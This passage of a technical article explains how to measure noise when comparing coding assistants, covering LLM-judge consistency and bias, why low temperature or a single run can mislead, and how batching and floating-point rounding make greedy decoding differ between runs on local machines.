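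An ICC also depends on which answers the graders scored. If the answers are all about equally good, even small disagreements produce a low ICC. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and found that a related reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Comparing ICCs from different question sets is therefore risky.

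### How SWE-QA uses a model as judge

Peng and colleagues had too many answers to grade by hand, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It compared each answer with the reference and scored correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence out of 20 each. It did this five times per answer, and a majority vote decided the score on each dimension. Because models may favour their own writing, the researchers chose a judge that was not one of the six models in the test. They also hid which system had written each answer and shuffled the order.

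As a check, three professional engineers graded GPT-5.1's answers on the same scale without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method, all with GPT-5.1 | Model judge | Engineers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 61.41 | 66.43 | 5.02 |
| Retrieval, one function per chunk | 66.57 | 73.46 | 6.89 |
| Retrieval, overlapping windows | 66.79 | 73.62 | 6.83 |
| Agent (SWE-agent) | 69.20 | 81.79 | 12.59 |
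| Agent (OpenHands) | 70.79 | 82.33 | 11.54 |

The engineers gave higher scores than the judge throughout but ranked the methods in the same order. The judge's prompt probably explains some of the difference, since it told the judge to be strict and said that scores of 16 or more should be rare. But the gap varied between methods. OpenHands beat direct prompting by 15.9 points according to the engineers and by 9.4 according to the judge, so the judge's scores are a poor guide to the size of an improvement. The check covers only five averages for one model, so it doesn't show how well the judge and the engineers agreed on individual answers, or whether they would rank two different models in the same order.

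The choice of dimensions also affects the scores. With direct prompting, GPT-5.1 had no access to the repository, yet 33 of its 61 points came from relevance and clarity. Points that nearly every fluent answer receives raise all the scores without helping to distinguish the models.

The five votes are repeated judgments of one answer, so they measure and reduce noise in the judge, but not in the answers. To measure that as well, Peng and colleagues would have needed to ask the assistant the same question more than once.

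### How much judges vary when they score the same answer twice

Yang and colleagues tested whether a checklist makes a judge more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the checklists, a second model checked that the repository contained evidence for each item, and human reviewers removed questions with faulty checklists. The judge had to write its reasons before each mark and choose the mark from a preset list. Yang and colleagues ran this judge five times on the answers of three models, then repeated this with a prompt modelled on SWE-QA's. The table gives the standard deviation and range of each model's overall score across the five runs, in percentage points.

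| Model | SWE-QA-style scores: standard deviation (range) | Checklist: standard deviation (range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9 (6.9) | 1.7 (3.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 (8.3) | 1.5 (3.2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3 (7.8) | 2.4 (5.2) |

The checklist reduced the standard deviation by between 27% and 57%. With the SWE-QA-style prompt, one answer by Claude Opus 4.5 got 50% in one run, where the judge treated a claim as contradicting the reference, and 90% in another, where it treated the same claim as a useful elaboration. With the checklist, the judge identified the same missing fact in all five runs. The models' checklist scores were about 14 points higher in this experiment than in the main results, so it probably didn't use all 500 questions. The experiment also measured only the judge's consistency, not its agreement with human graders.

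Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any criterion that at least two of their three expert reviewers considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. They then compared three model judges with human graders on 200 verdicts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.78 and 0.88, and they chose the best, Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge. When an Opus 4.5 judge scored 30 saved answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria.

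That leaves about four criteria on which the verdict changed. Because an answer must pass every criterion, these changes could have switched up to four of the 30 answers (13%) between pass and fail. The actual number may be lower, since an answer that fails another criterion fails anyway.

Gerek and colleagues studied patches rather than explanations. An agent explored the repository and wrote a checklist for each task. GPT-5.4 then judged patches against the checklist, seeing only the task description and the changed lines. It judged each of 400 patches five times, and 275 got exactly the same score every time. The average standard deviation was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4.8% of the verdicts on individual criteria varied. Scores in the middle of the scale varied more than high ones.

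Writing a new checklist for the same task made scores vary about four times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.081 between checklists, and changed the ranking of the patches within a task more. A team should therefore finish its checklist before scoring anything and use the same one for both models.

Judges are not always this consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older, smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, give overall scores for answers to 29 questions in 50 trials. The judges' inconsistency accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. Using weaker models and not scoring separate criteria may both have contributed to this inconsistency.

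### Judges that are consistently wrong

A judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Gerek and colleagues found four patches whose only change was the same one-line edit to a Django setting, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Judging each patch repeatedly might give it a stable score, but it can't show which score is right.

Zhu measured such errors by constructing 210 short answers to science questions, so he knew which facts each one contained. His judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. In these, it accepted 10.4% of the absent facts but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Averaging more judgments wouldn't correct this leniency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) concludes from an experiment on essay scoring that repetition makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias. In that experiment, lowering the judges' temperature from 0.7 to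 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats but hardly changed how strict the judges were.

A judge that favours one model does more harm to a comparison than one that is equally lenient towards both, because much of the equal leniency cancels out. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 general conversation questions and judge one another. Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself the joint highest score, while the other four judges all ranked it last. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding judges reduces this kind of error but adding questions doesn't. For the team, this means choosing a judge unrelated to models A and B and having developers grade a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

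### Separating judge noise from answer noise

The team can measure the noise from the judge and the noise from the assistant's answers in two steps. It first saves one answer to a question and has the judge score it several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Any variation in these scores comes from the judge. It then asks the assistant the same question several times and has the judge score each new answer once. These scores vary because of both the judge and the answers, so subtracting the first variance from the second estimates the variance due to the answers alone.

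For example, suppose the judge scores one saved answer five times and gives it 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5 points out of seven, a variance of 0.2. Five new answers to the same question get 5, 3, 6, 4 and 5 points, a variance of 1.3. The estimated variance of the answers themselves is then 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the judge accounts for about 15% of the total variance. Five scores are too few for a reliable estimate, so the team should repeat both measurements on many questions and average each variance across questions before subtracting.

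A simplified version of Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues' formula shows how each kind of noise affects the final score. With *N* questions, *K* trials of each and *R* judgments of each answer by the same judge,

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{NK} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{NKR}$$

The three variances on the right measure differences between questions, between answers to the same question, and between judgments of the same answer. Judging each answer more times reduces only the last term, so with one trial per question the answer term stays at *σ<sub>A</sub>²/N*.

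The procedure measures judge noise for only one judge prompt. Zhu advises also varying the prompt's wording, because a judge may give the same verdict every time under one wording and a different verdict under another.

The team can measure how much its judge's verdicts vary by having it score the 80 saved answers again, without rerunning either assistant. If several verdicts change, the scoring could account for part of the four-answer difference between A and B. Even if none change, the team has to ask model A the questions again to find out whether it would get 27 right a second time.

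## The argument for asking each question once at low temperature

Many testers think that repeating a run isn't worth the time if the temperature is low. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. At a low temperature, the most probable token gets nearly all the probability.
2. Repeated trials of a question therefore give nearly the same answer.
3. One trial therefore shows what the model does with that question.
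4. A difference between two models' scores therefore reflects the models and not chance.

### How researchers justify a single run

Researchers seldom write out the whole argument, but some state part of it. Peng and colleagues use temperature 0 "to avoid the influence of randomness". *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which tests models on problems in the theory of computation, also uses temperature 0, to make outputs as deterministic as the provider allows. It acknowledges that repeated requests may still give different outputs, for example because the provider updates the model or changes how it runs.

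*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of how well compressed models use tools in Polish, reports a check of this assumption. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave a model one short task twice, reloading the model in between, and got identical output, so they used a single seed at temperature 0 throughout. They later repeated one set of 80 tasks with a different graphics driver, and all 80 came out exactly as before. This is good evidence that greedy decoding can repeat itself on a fixed machine. But their data also showed that greedy decoding wasn't reproducible for every task within a run, and they describe each of their results as "a single draw".

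Mohammed and colleagues were more cautious. They used a temperature of 0.01 "for near deterministic results" but still asked each RubberDuckBench question three times in case the answers varied. Grok 4 earned full marks on two questions in every trial, and on a third question in only some trials. If only full marks counted as a pass, a single run could have produced either two or three passes out of 15. Grok 4 ran on a hosted service, so the variation may have come from the servers rather than the sampling.

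### Near-ties between tokens

The first step is true of most tokens but not of near-ties, where two candidates have almost the same probability. Dividing the raw scores by *T* has the same effect as raising the ratio of two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/*T*:

$$\frac{p_1(T)}{p_2(T)} = \left(\frac{p_1(1)}{p_2(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 52% and another 48% at temperature 1. The ratio is 1.083, and at temperature 0.1 it becomes 1.083 to the tenth power, or about 2.23, which is a split of 69% to 31%. Two trials choose the same token with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of the likelier token. The last column of the table shows this probability raised to the tenth power, which is the chance that two trials choose the same token in all ten of ten such choices.

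| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token | Two trials agree once | Two trials agree ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 50.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 51.9% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | 57.2% | 0.38% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

At the team's setting of 0.1, two trials would agree at all ten near-ties less than 1% of the time. Ten is a plausible number for an agent. In SWE-QA, the models wrote an average of 1,930 tokens per question with OpenHands and 4,627 with SWE-agent, so ten near-ties would be about one token in 190 or one in 460.

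The two tokens do have to be nearly tied. If the split at temperature 1 is 60 to 40, the less likely token has only a 1.7% chance at temperature 0.1, and if it is 70 to 30, the chance is about 0.02%. A low temperature therefore removes most of the randomness, except where the top tokens are almost equally likely. After the first disagreement, the two trials continue from different texts, so they can keep diverging even if one token is much more likely than the others at every later step.

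Asking each question once is enough if the mark would be the same every time, even if the text varies. Many near-ties are between two wordings of the same thing. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of its code per experiment at temperature 0. The differences were cosmetic, in variable names, organisation and comments, and every version was correct. However, because the model always passed, we can't tell from this result whether variation would change its marks on harder tasks, and model A failed 13 of the team's 40 questions.

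An agent may also have a near-tie between two files to open or two search terms, and everything the model reads afterwards depends on the choice. If just one of the ten near-ties at temperature 0.1 decides whether the answer passes, two trials get different marks 43% of the time.

Shorter answers leave less room for runs to differ. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between two courses of action in each of 225 short scenarios about cultural values. It repeated every scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0 and found almost no variation. A second run would add very little for questions like these, but a developer's question may need several searches and a long explanation.

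A stable total doesn't prove that the individual answers are stable, because changes can cancel out. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs under the same conditions. Its overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the requirements. Users can't set GPT-5's temperature, so this was not a low-temperature test, but changes can cancel out at any temperature.

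### Low temperature and temperature zero

Only a temperature of 0 is meant to remove chance altogether, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out, though testers often treat 0.1 and 0.01 as the same setting. A very small value still leaves the closest choices to chance. At 0.01, a 52 to 48 split between two tokens means the model almost always picks the likelier one, but a 50.1 to 49.9 split becomes only about 60 to 40.

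The second step is much stronger at a temperature of exactly 0, and it would always hold if the model computed exactly the same token scores every time. In practice, tiny numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' scores varied between runs even at 0. A team that wants greedy decoding should still use 0 rather than 0.1, because 0.1 adds easily avoidable randomness.

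### Whether a repeatable answer is typical

Even if the answers repeated perfectly, the third step would still need the repeated answer to represent what the model usually does, and greedy decoding doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose an agent has to find where a setting takes effect. At temperature 1, it starts by searching for the setting's name in 40% of trials, opening the configuration file in 35% and reading the tests in 25%. If only the search leads to the right answer, the agent passes 40% of the time at temperature 1, 79% at 0.1 and always at 0. If only opening the configuration file leads to it, the agent passes 35% of the time at temperature 1 and never at 0. In both cases, a single trial at temperature 0 scores 1 or 0 on a question where the model's success at its usual temperature is uncertain.

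Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives two examples of what can go wrong. In both, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. In the first, its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. In the second example, the chances range from one third to 1. The table splits the variance per question into the parts due to differences between questions and variation between trials.

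| | Chances from 0 to 1, *T* = 1 | Same, *T* = 0 | Chances from ⅓ to 1, *T* = 1 | Same, *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Variance between trials | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total with one trial | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first example, temperature 0 removes all the variation between trials but triples the variation between questions, and the total stays the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes no difference to the total if the tester asks each question once, but it makes the total higher if the tester runs more trials, because repetition reduces only the variation between trials. With four trials per question at temperature 1, the total falls from 1/4 to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. At temperature 0, it stays at 1/4 however many trials the tester runs. For a set of 40 questions, the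 standard error is 7.9 percentage points at temperature 0 and 5.6 with four trials at temperature 1.

The second example adds a bias. The model is right two thirds of the time at temperature 1, but its chance of answering correctly is above one half on three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75% at temperature 0. The single-trial variance is slightly lower than before, so the score is more precise, but it estimates a different quantity.

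Such a bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of passing each question at temperature 1, while another always passes 70% of the questions and always fails the rest. The second model leads by 70% to 60% at temperature 1, but the first leads by 100% to 70% at temperature 0. Real models are less extreme, but the example shows that lowering the temperature helps a model more if it is right slightly more often than not on many questions.

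Real answers are longer than one token, unlike those in Miller's examples, so greedy decoding doesn't simply turn the most common answer into the only one. The extra variance between questions matters only to a team that wants to predict performance on other questions. Miller makes an exception for testers who want to study the model at the lower temperature. If the team's developers will use the assistant at 0.1, then 0.1 is the right setting for the test.

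The measured effect of temperature varies between models. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), a test of reasoning about code in seven repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.98% at temperature 0 and 67.98% at temperature 1. It scored up to 2.1 percentage points higher at temperature 1 on six of the repositories and the same on the seventh. The choice of temperature would rarely change a conclusion about that model. It could easily change one about DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight model trained for coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0.

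### What a fixed seed adds

Testers who sample at a temperature above 0 sometimes fix the seed to make the run repeatable. To choose a token, the decoder can draw a number between 0 and 1 and compare it with the tokens' probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 69% and 31%, a number below 0.69 selects the likelier token and a higher one selects the other. If a given seed produces 0.75 at that point, every run with that seed takes the less likely token, even though the model would choose it in only 31% of trials across different seeds.

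A fixed seed repeats the same draw but doesn't make that draw typical. If a model passes a question 60% of the time and the chosen seed leads to a fail, running it 100 times with that seed produces 100 fails. To estimate the 60% pass rate, the tester has to use different seeds. Giving models A and B the same seed doesn't give them equally lucky draws either, because they assign different probabilities to the tokens, and the same random number can select a likely token for one and an unlikely token for the other.

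Hosted services may not return the same response when a question is repeated. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* describes only a "best effort" to return the same response for a fixed seed. It also states that changing the temperature can change the response under the same seed, so fixing the seed doesn't isolate the effect of a new setting.

### Temperatures in tests and in everyday use

A low-temperature score can be accurate but measure the model at a setting nobody on the team will use. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran five open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They set the temperature to 0.6 because the vendors recommend it and users typically keep it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) describes Nightjar, a system in which prompts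 and programs share state, and uses a temperature of 1 to help the agents perform well.

Google strongly recommends leaving all Gemini 3 models at the default temperature of 1. Google Cloud warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. To see how a loop could arise, suppose a model has just repeated a passage and, at temperature 1, has an 80% chance of starting it again and a 20% chance of moving on. At that setting, it leaves the loop after five passes on average. At 0.1, its chance of leaving is about one in a million per pass, and at 0 it never leaves. The scaffold then stops the trial at a time or step limit, and the answer fails. If this happens to model B and not to model A, the difference between them is real but might disappear at the recommended setting.

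Not every developer follows the recommendation. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the model makes unrequested changes to code at temperature 1. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to check which temperature a team's developers use rather than assume they keep the default.

Testers can't set a low temperature on several current hosted models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests and warns that some values return an error. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who tried to use 0.1 with a GPT-5 model reports receiving the message "Only the default (1) value is supported". The documentation for Moonshot AI's Kimi models lists the temperature of one group of them as "Cannot be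 modified".

The software developer Schmalbach reports that, according to Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, and future generations will return an error instead. A tester who requests 0.1 from one of these two models gets a normal answer rather than an error, and so may report a temperature that was never used. Testers should check each model's documentation before relying on low temperature to justify asking each question once.

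Programs for local inference still let the user set the temperature, so the team can run models A and B at 0.1. But it should first check which temperature each model's developer recommends and which one the team's chosen scaffold will send in daily use. If those values differ from 0.1, the test should use them, even though the answers will then vary more.

### When a single run is a reasonable choice

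Cost is the most common reason for running a test only once. The evaluation in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) covered five sets of coding tasks and cost more than $20,000, which ruled out repeating it on a large scale. The researchers argue that chance is unlikely to have changed their overall trends, partly because the coding agent Codex scored about the same on one of the sets as it had in an earlier study. This supports the broad trends reasonably well, but it compares averages for only one agent, so it provides little evidence about differences between agents with similar scores.

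One compromise is to repeat only some of the combinations being tested. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares 32 combinations of task set, agent and method. Running each three times would have cost about $7,500, or $78 per run. The researchers repeated the 8 baseline combinations and 9 of the other 24, then used the noise they measured to judge the 15 they ran only once. This works if the unrepeated combinations are about as noisy as the repeated ones, which the researchers checked using the 9 non-baseline combinations they had repeated.

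Cost is a weaker argument against repeating a set of 40 questions. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, one run would cost about $31 if it used as many tokens as the OpenHands average in SWE-QA. A better objection is that the team could spend the time on new questions instead. This objection also applies to a local test.

The strongest argument for a single trial is that low temperature also makes debugging easier. A developer investigating why the scaffold failed to open a file wants the failure to happen again, so that they can fix the fault and confirm that this particular failure has gone. A better score after an edit doesn't necessarily mean that the edit improved the answers, however, because even an irrelevant change to a prompt shifts the model's probabilities slightly and may tip a near-tie.

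A single run can also be enough when the difference is very large. The variance of a pass-or-fail mark between trials is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a pass, and this is never more than 1/4. If the trials are independent, the run-to-run standard deviation of the difference between two models' totals on *N* questions is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{N\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right)} = \sqrt{N/2}$$

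With 40 questions, run-to-run noise gives the difference between two agents' scores a standard deviation of at most 4.5 questions. This bound holds at any temperature, and using it doesn't require measuring the actual noise. The two agents that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues ran with Gemini 3 Flash differed by about 50 percentage points, which would be a lead of 20 on 40 questions. That is more than four times the largest possible standard deviation, so one run of each agent is enough to rule out run-to-run noise as the cause.

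Differences between competing assistants are usually much smaller. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that typical improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points are within the variation between single runs. The Nightjar researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times at temperature 0. Nightjar passed 77% of the tests on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, while manually written programs passed 74%, with a standard deviation of 1. If single-run scores are roughly normally distributed with these standard deviations, the manual programs would score higher in almost a quarter of one-run comparisons.

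Model A's lead of four questions is smaller than the largest possible standard deviation of 4.5, so it could be due to noise. The actual noise may be far lower. If each model had only eight questions that could go either way with equal probability, and the other 32 never changed, the standard deviation would be 2 questions, half the lead. With only one trial per question, the team can't tell which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

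## Why identical runs differ at temperature zero on a local machine

At temperature 0 the decoder makes no random choices, so two trials of the same question can differ only if the model's raw scores differ or if something outside the model changes its input. The scores can differ because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different sum. The order usually changes because the model is processing other requests at the same time. A team that runs its own models can often prevent this.

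### From a rounded sum to a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. They round the result of every addition to fit. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012. If it works from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1000, but the second gives 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010.

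Real formats are binary and keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, describes a test with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

The order of addition depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). A good kernel keeps all of the GPU's many cores busy, and how it does so depends on the batch, the set of requests that the model processes together. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch has only one row, each core adds two of its numbers, and the kernel then combines the two sums. If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds them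 from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would add up to 1010 on its own and to 1000 in the larger batch.

Most fast kernels aren't batch-invariant, so the result of a request can depend on what else is in the batch. The hardware can also affect the result, because a GPU with more cores or different instructions may need a different kernel to run at full speed.

These differences are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case, in which two answers to the same question were identical up to one word. In the first answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first answer and "have" in the second.

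The size of this shift probably comes from the number format. A ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the raw scores. In BF16, the 16-bit format used here, 0.125 is the gap between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, rounding one of them the other way would have been enough to turn a lead of six percentage points into a tie.

Once two runs differ by one token, the rest of their text usually differs too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again under load, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first difference, most soon had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

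The article from Thinking Machines Lab reports an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model completed the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the experiment was repeated with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

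### Why GPUs are not random in themselves

Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, say identical runs differ because the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the sum depends on that order. Some kernels do work this way, using an operation called an atomic add that adds each core's result as it arrives.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model normally uses no atomic adds when it generates text. Its kernels combine partial sums in a set order, even though the cores work in parallel. In one test, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results. Multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, but each result was repeatable.

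The batch is the unpredictable part. On a shared server, it depends on what other people send at that moment, which no single user can see. Batches are also unpredictable on servers that use ordinary processors (CPUs). Yuan and colleagues' measurements still hold, because they show how much the output changes under different conditions, whatever changes the order of addition.

One llama.cpp user reported an exception, in which a greedy request gave repeatable answers on a CPU and an NVIDIA card but varying answers on an AMD graphics card. It's worth testing whether a particular machine gives repeatable answers before relying on it.

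### Which token probabilities change

Counting different texts reveals a numerical difference only when it changes a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single GPU, and tried four kinds of GPU. They batched each of ten general-knowledge questions with other questions 50 times per setting, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged.

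The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Results were similar across the models and GPUs. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

The softmax formula explains the pattern. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change in a score has more effect on a middling probability. With only two candidate tokens, a small change *δ* in the difference between their scores changes a token's probability *p* by about

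$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

With *δ* = 0.125, the effect is 3.1 percentage points at a probability of 50%, 1.1 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. It shrinks gradually, so 0.2 and 0.8 are not sharp boundaries.

At temperature 0, most of these changes don't affect which token is chosen, since a token that falls from 80% to 78% is still the most likely. They matter more at the team's setting of 0.1, because dividing the scores by 0.1 multiplies every difference by ten. A shift of 0.125 in the difference between two tokens' scores then turns an even split into 78% to 22%, so the decoder may pick a different token even when the same seed produces the same random number.

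Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run by counting the token probabilities that are far from 0 and 1. They didn't test how well this works, and their prompts involved no code or tools.

### Number formats and accuracy

A format with more digits makes rounding errors smaller, so they change fewer tokens. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. For example, Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In BF16, the result is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, and 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time. In FP32, it is 1.0043 either way.

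They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, for 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME'24) and a set of easy programming problems (LiveCodeBench-Easy). The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

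| Model | AIME'24: FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | LiveCodeBench-Easy: FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.37 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

On a set of only 30 problems, 9.15 points is a little under three problems. The reasoning models varied more, probably because they had more chances to reach a near-tie, with a limit of 32,768 tokens compared with 2,048 for the others. The first model's answers to the same AIME'24 problem also differed in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16. On another set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

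FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. The weights of a 30-billion-parameter model, for example, need 120 gigabytes instead of 60. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. For a single run with greedy decoding, they recommend FP32. Otherwise, they recommend several runs at a higher temperature.

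These figures measure variation across different machines and settings. A team that keeps one machine and one configuration should see less, and possibly none.

### What to expect from a local setup

The table shows when a local user can expect greedy decoding to produce the same text in two runs, provided the model's input is exactly the same in both.

| Situation | Identical output? |
|---|---|
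| One request at a time on one machine, with an empty prompt cache | Normally yes |
| Several requests in parallel | No |
| A prompt cache left over from earlier requests | Not reliably |
| Work split between CPU and GPU | Normally yes if the split stays the same, otherwise no |
| A different GPU | No |
| A new build of the software | Sometimes, but don't count on it |
| A different quantised file | No |

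#### One request at a time

If the server handles only one request at a time, the kernels get the same numbers in the same arrangement in every trial. The FAQ for SGLang, a program similar to vLLM for running models, recommends handling one request at a time and turning off the prompt cache for more repeatable output, but it describes the results only as "mostly deterministic". The earlier study of Polish tool use shows that exact repetition is possible in practice.

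A team can check its machine by running a few questions that produce long answers twice and comparing the answers character by character. Short answers are a poor check because they may contain no near-ties between tokens.

#### Several requests in parallel

Tests often produce parallel requests without anyone planning it. The test program may send several questions at once to save time, or an agent may start other agents. In llama.cpp, each active request occupies a slot. A 2024 version of llama.cpp's own tests requires identical results from repeated requests with the same seed when there is one slot. The two-slot case is disabled, with a note about nondeterminism in the shared cache. A later change, llama.cpp's *server : support unified cache across slots*, made four slots and a shared cache the default. One slot is therefore the better setting for repeatable output. Ollama's equivalent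 setting is `OLLAMA_NUM_PARALLEL`.

Runs that differ in text can still reach the same result. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems through SGLang with greedy decoding under three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. These problems are short and have a single number as the answer, so the share of changed results would probably be higher for an agent's longer tasks.

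vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default, because that would slow it down. vLLM's *Reproducibility* describes a setting that makes the scheduling repeatable when a program hands over all its prompts at once. The same requests then share a batch every time. This suits direct prompting or retrieval. It doesn't work for agents that send requests to a server, since each request arrives when the previous tool call ends. For a server, vLLM offers only the batch-invariant mode described below.

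According to the same page, vLLM's seed is 0 unless the user changes it, so results can stay the same between runs even at temperatures above 0. A team that restarts vLLM and repeats its test at temperature 0.1 may get the same random draws again.

#### Reused prompt cache

A model processes a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. It stores intermediate results for every token, known as keys and values, in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the server can reuse these results and process only the rest.

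Reusing the cache saves a lot of time but can change the order of addition. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel that handles tokens in blocks of 32 needs four blocks for a new prompt of 128 tokens. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and the kernel processes them separately from the other 48, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. The sums then have five parts instead of four.

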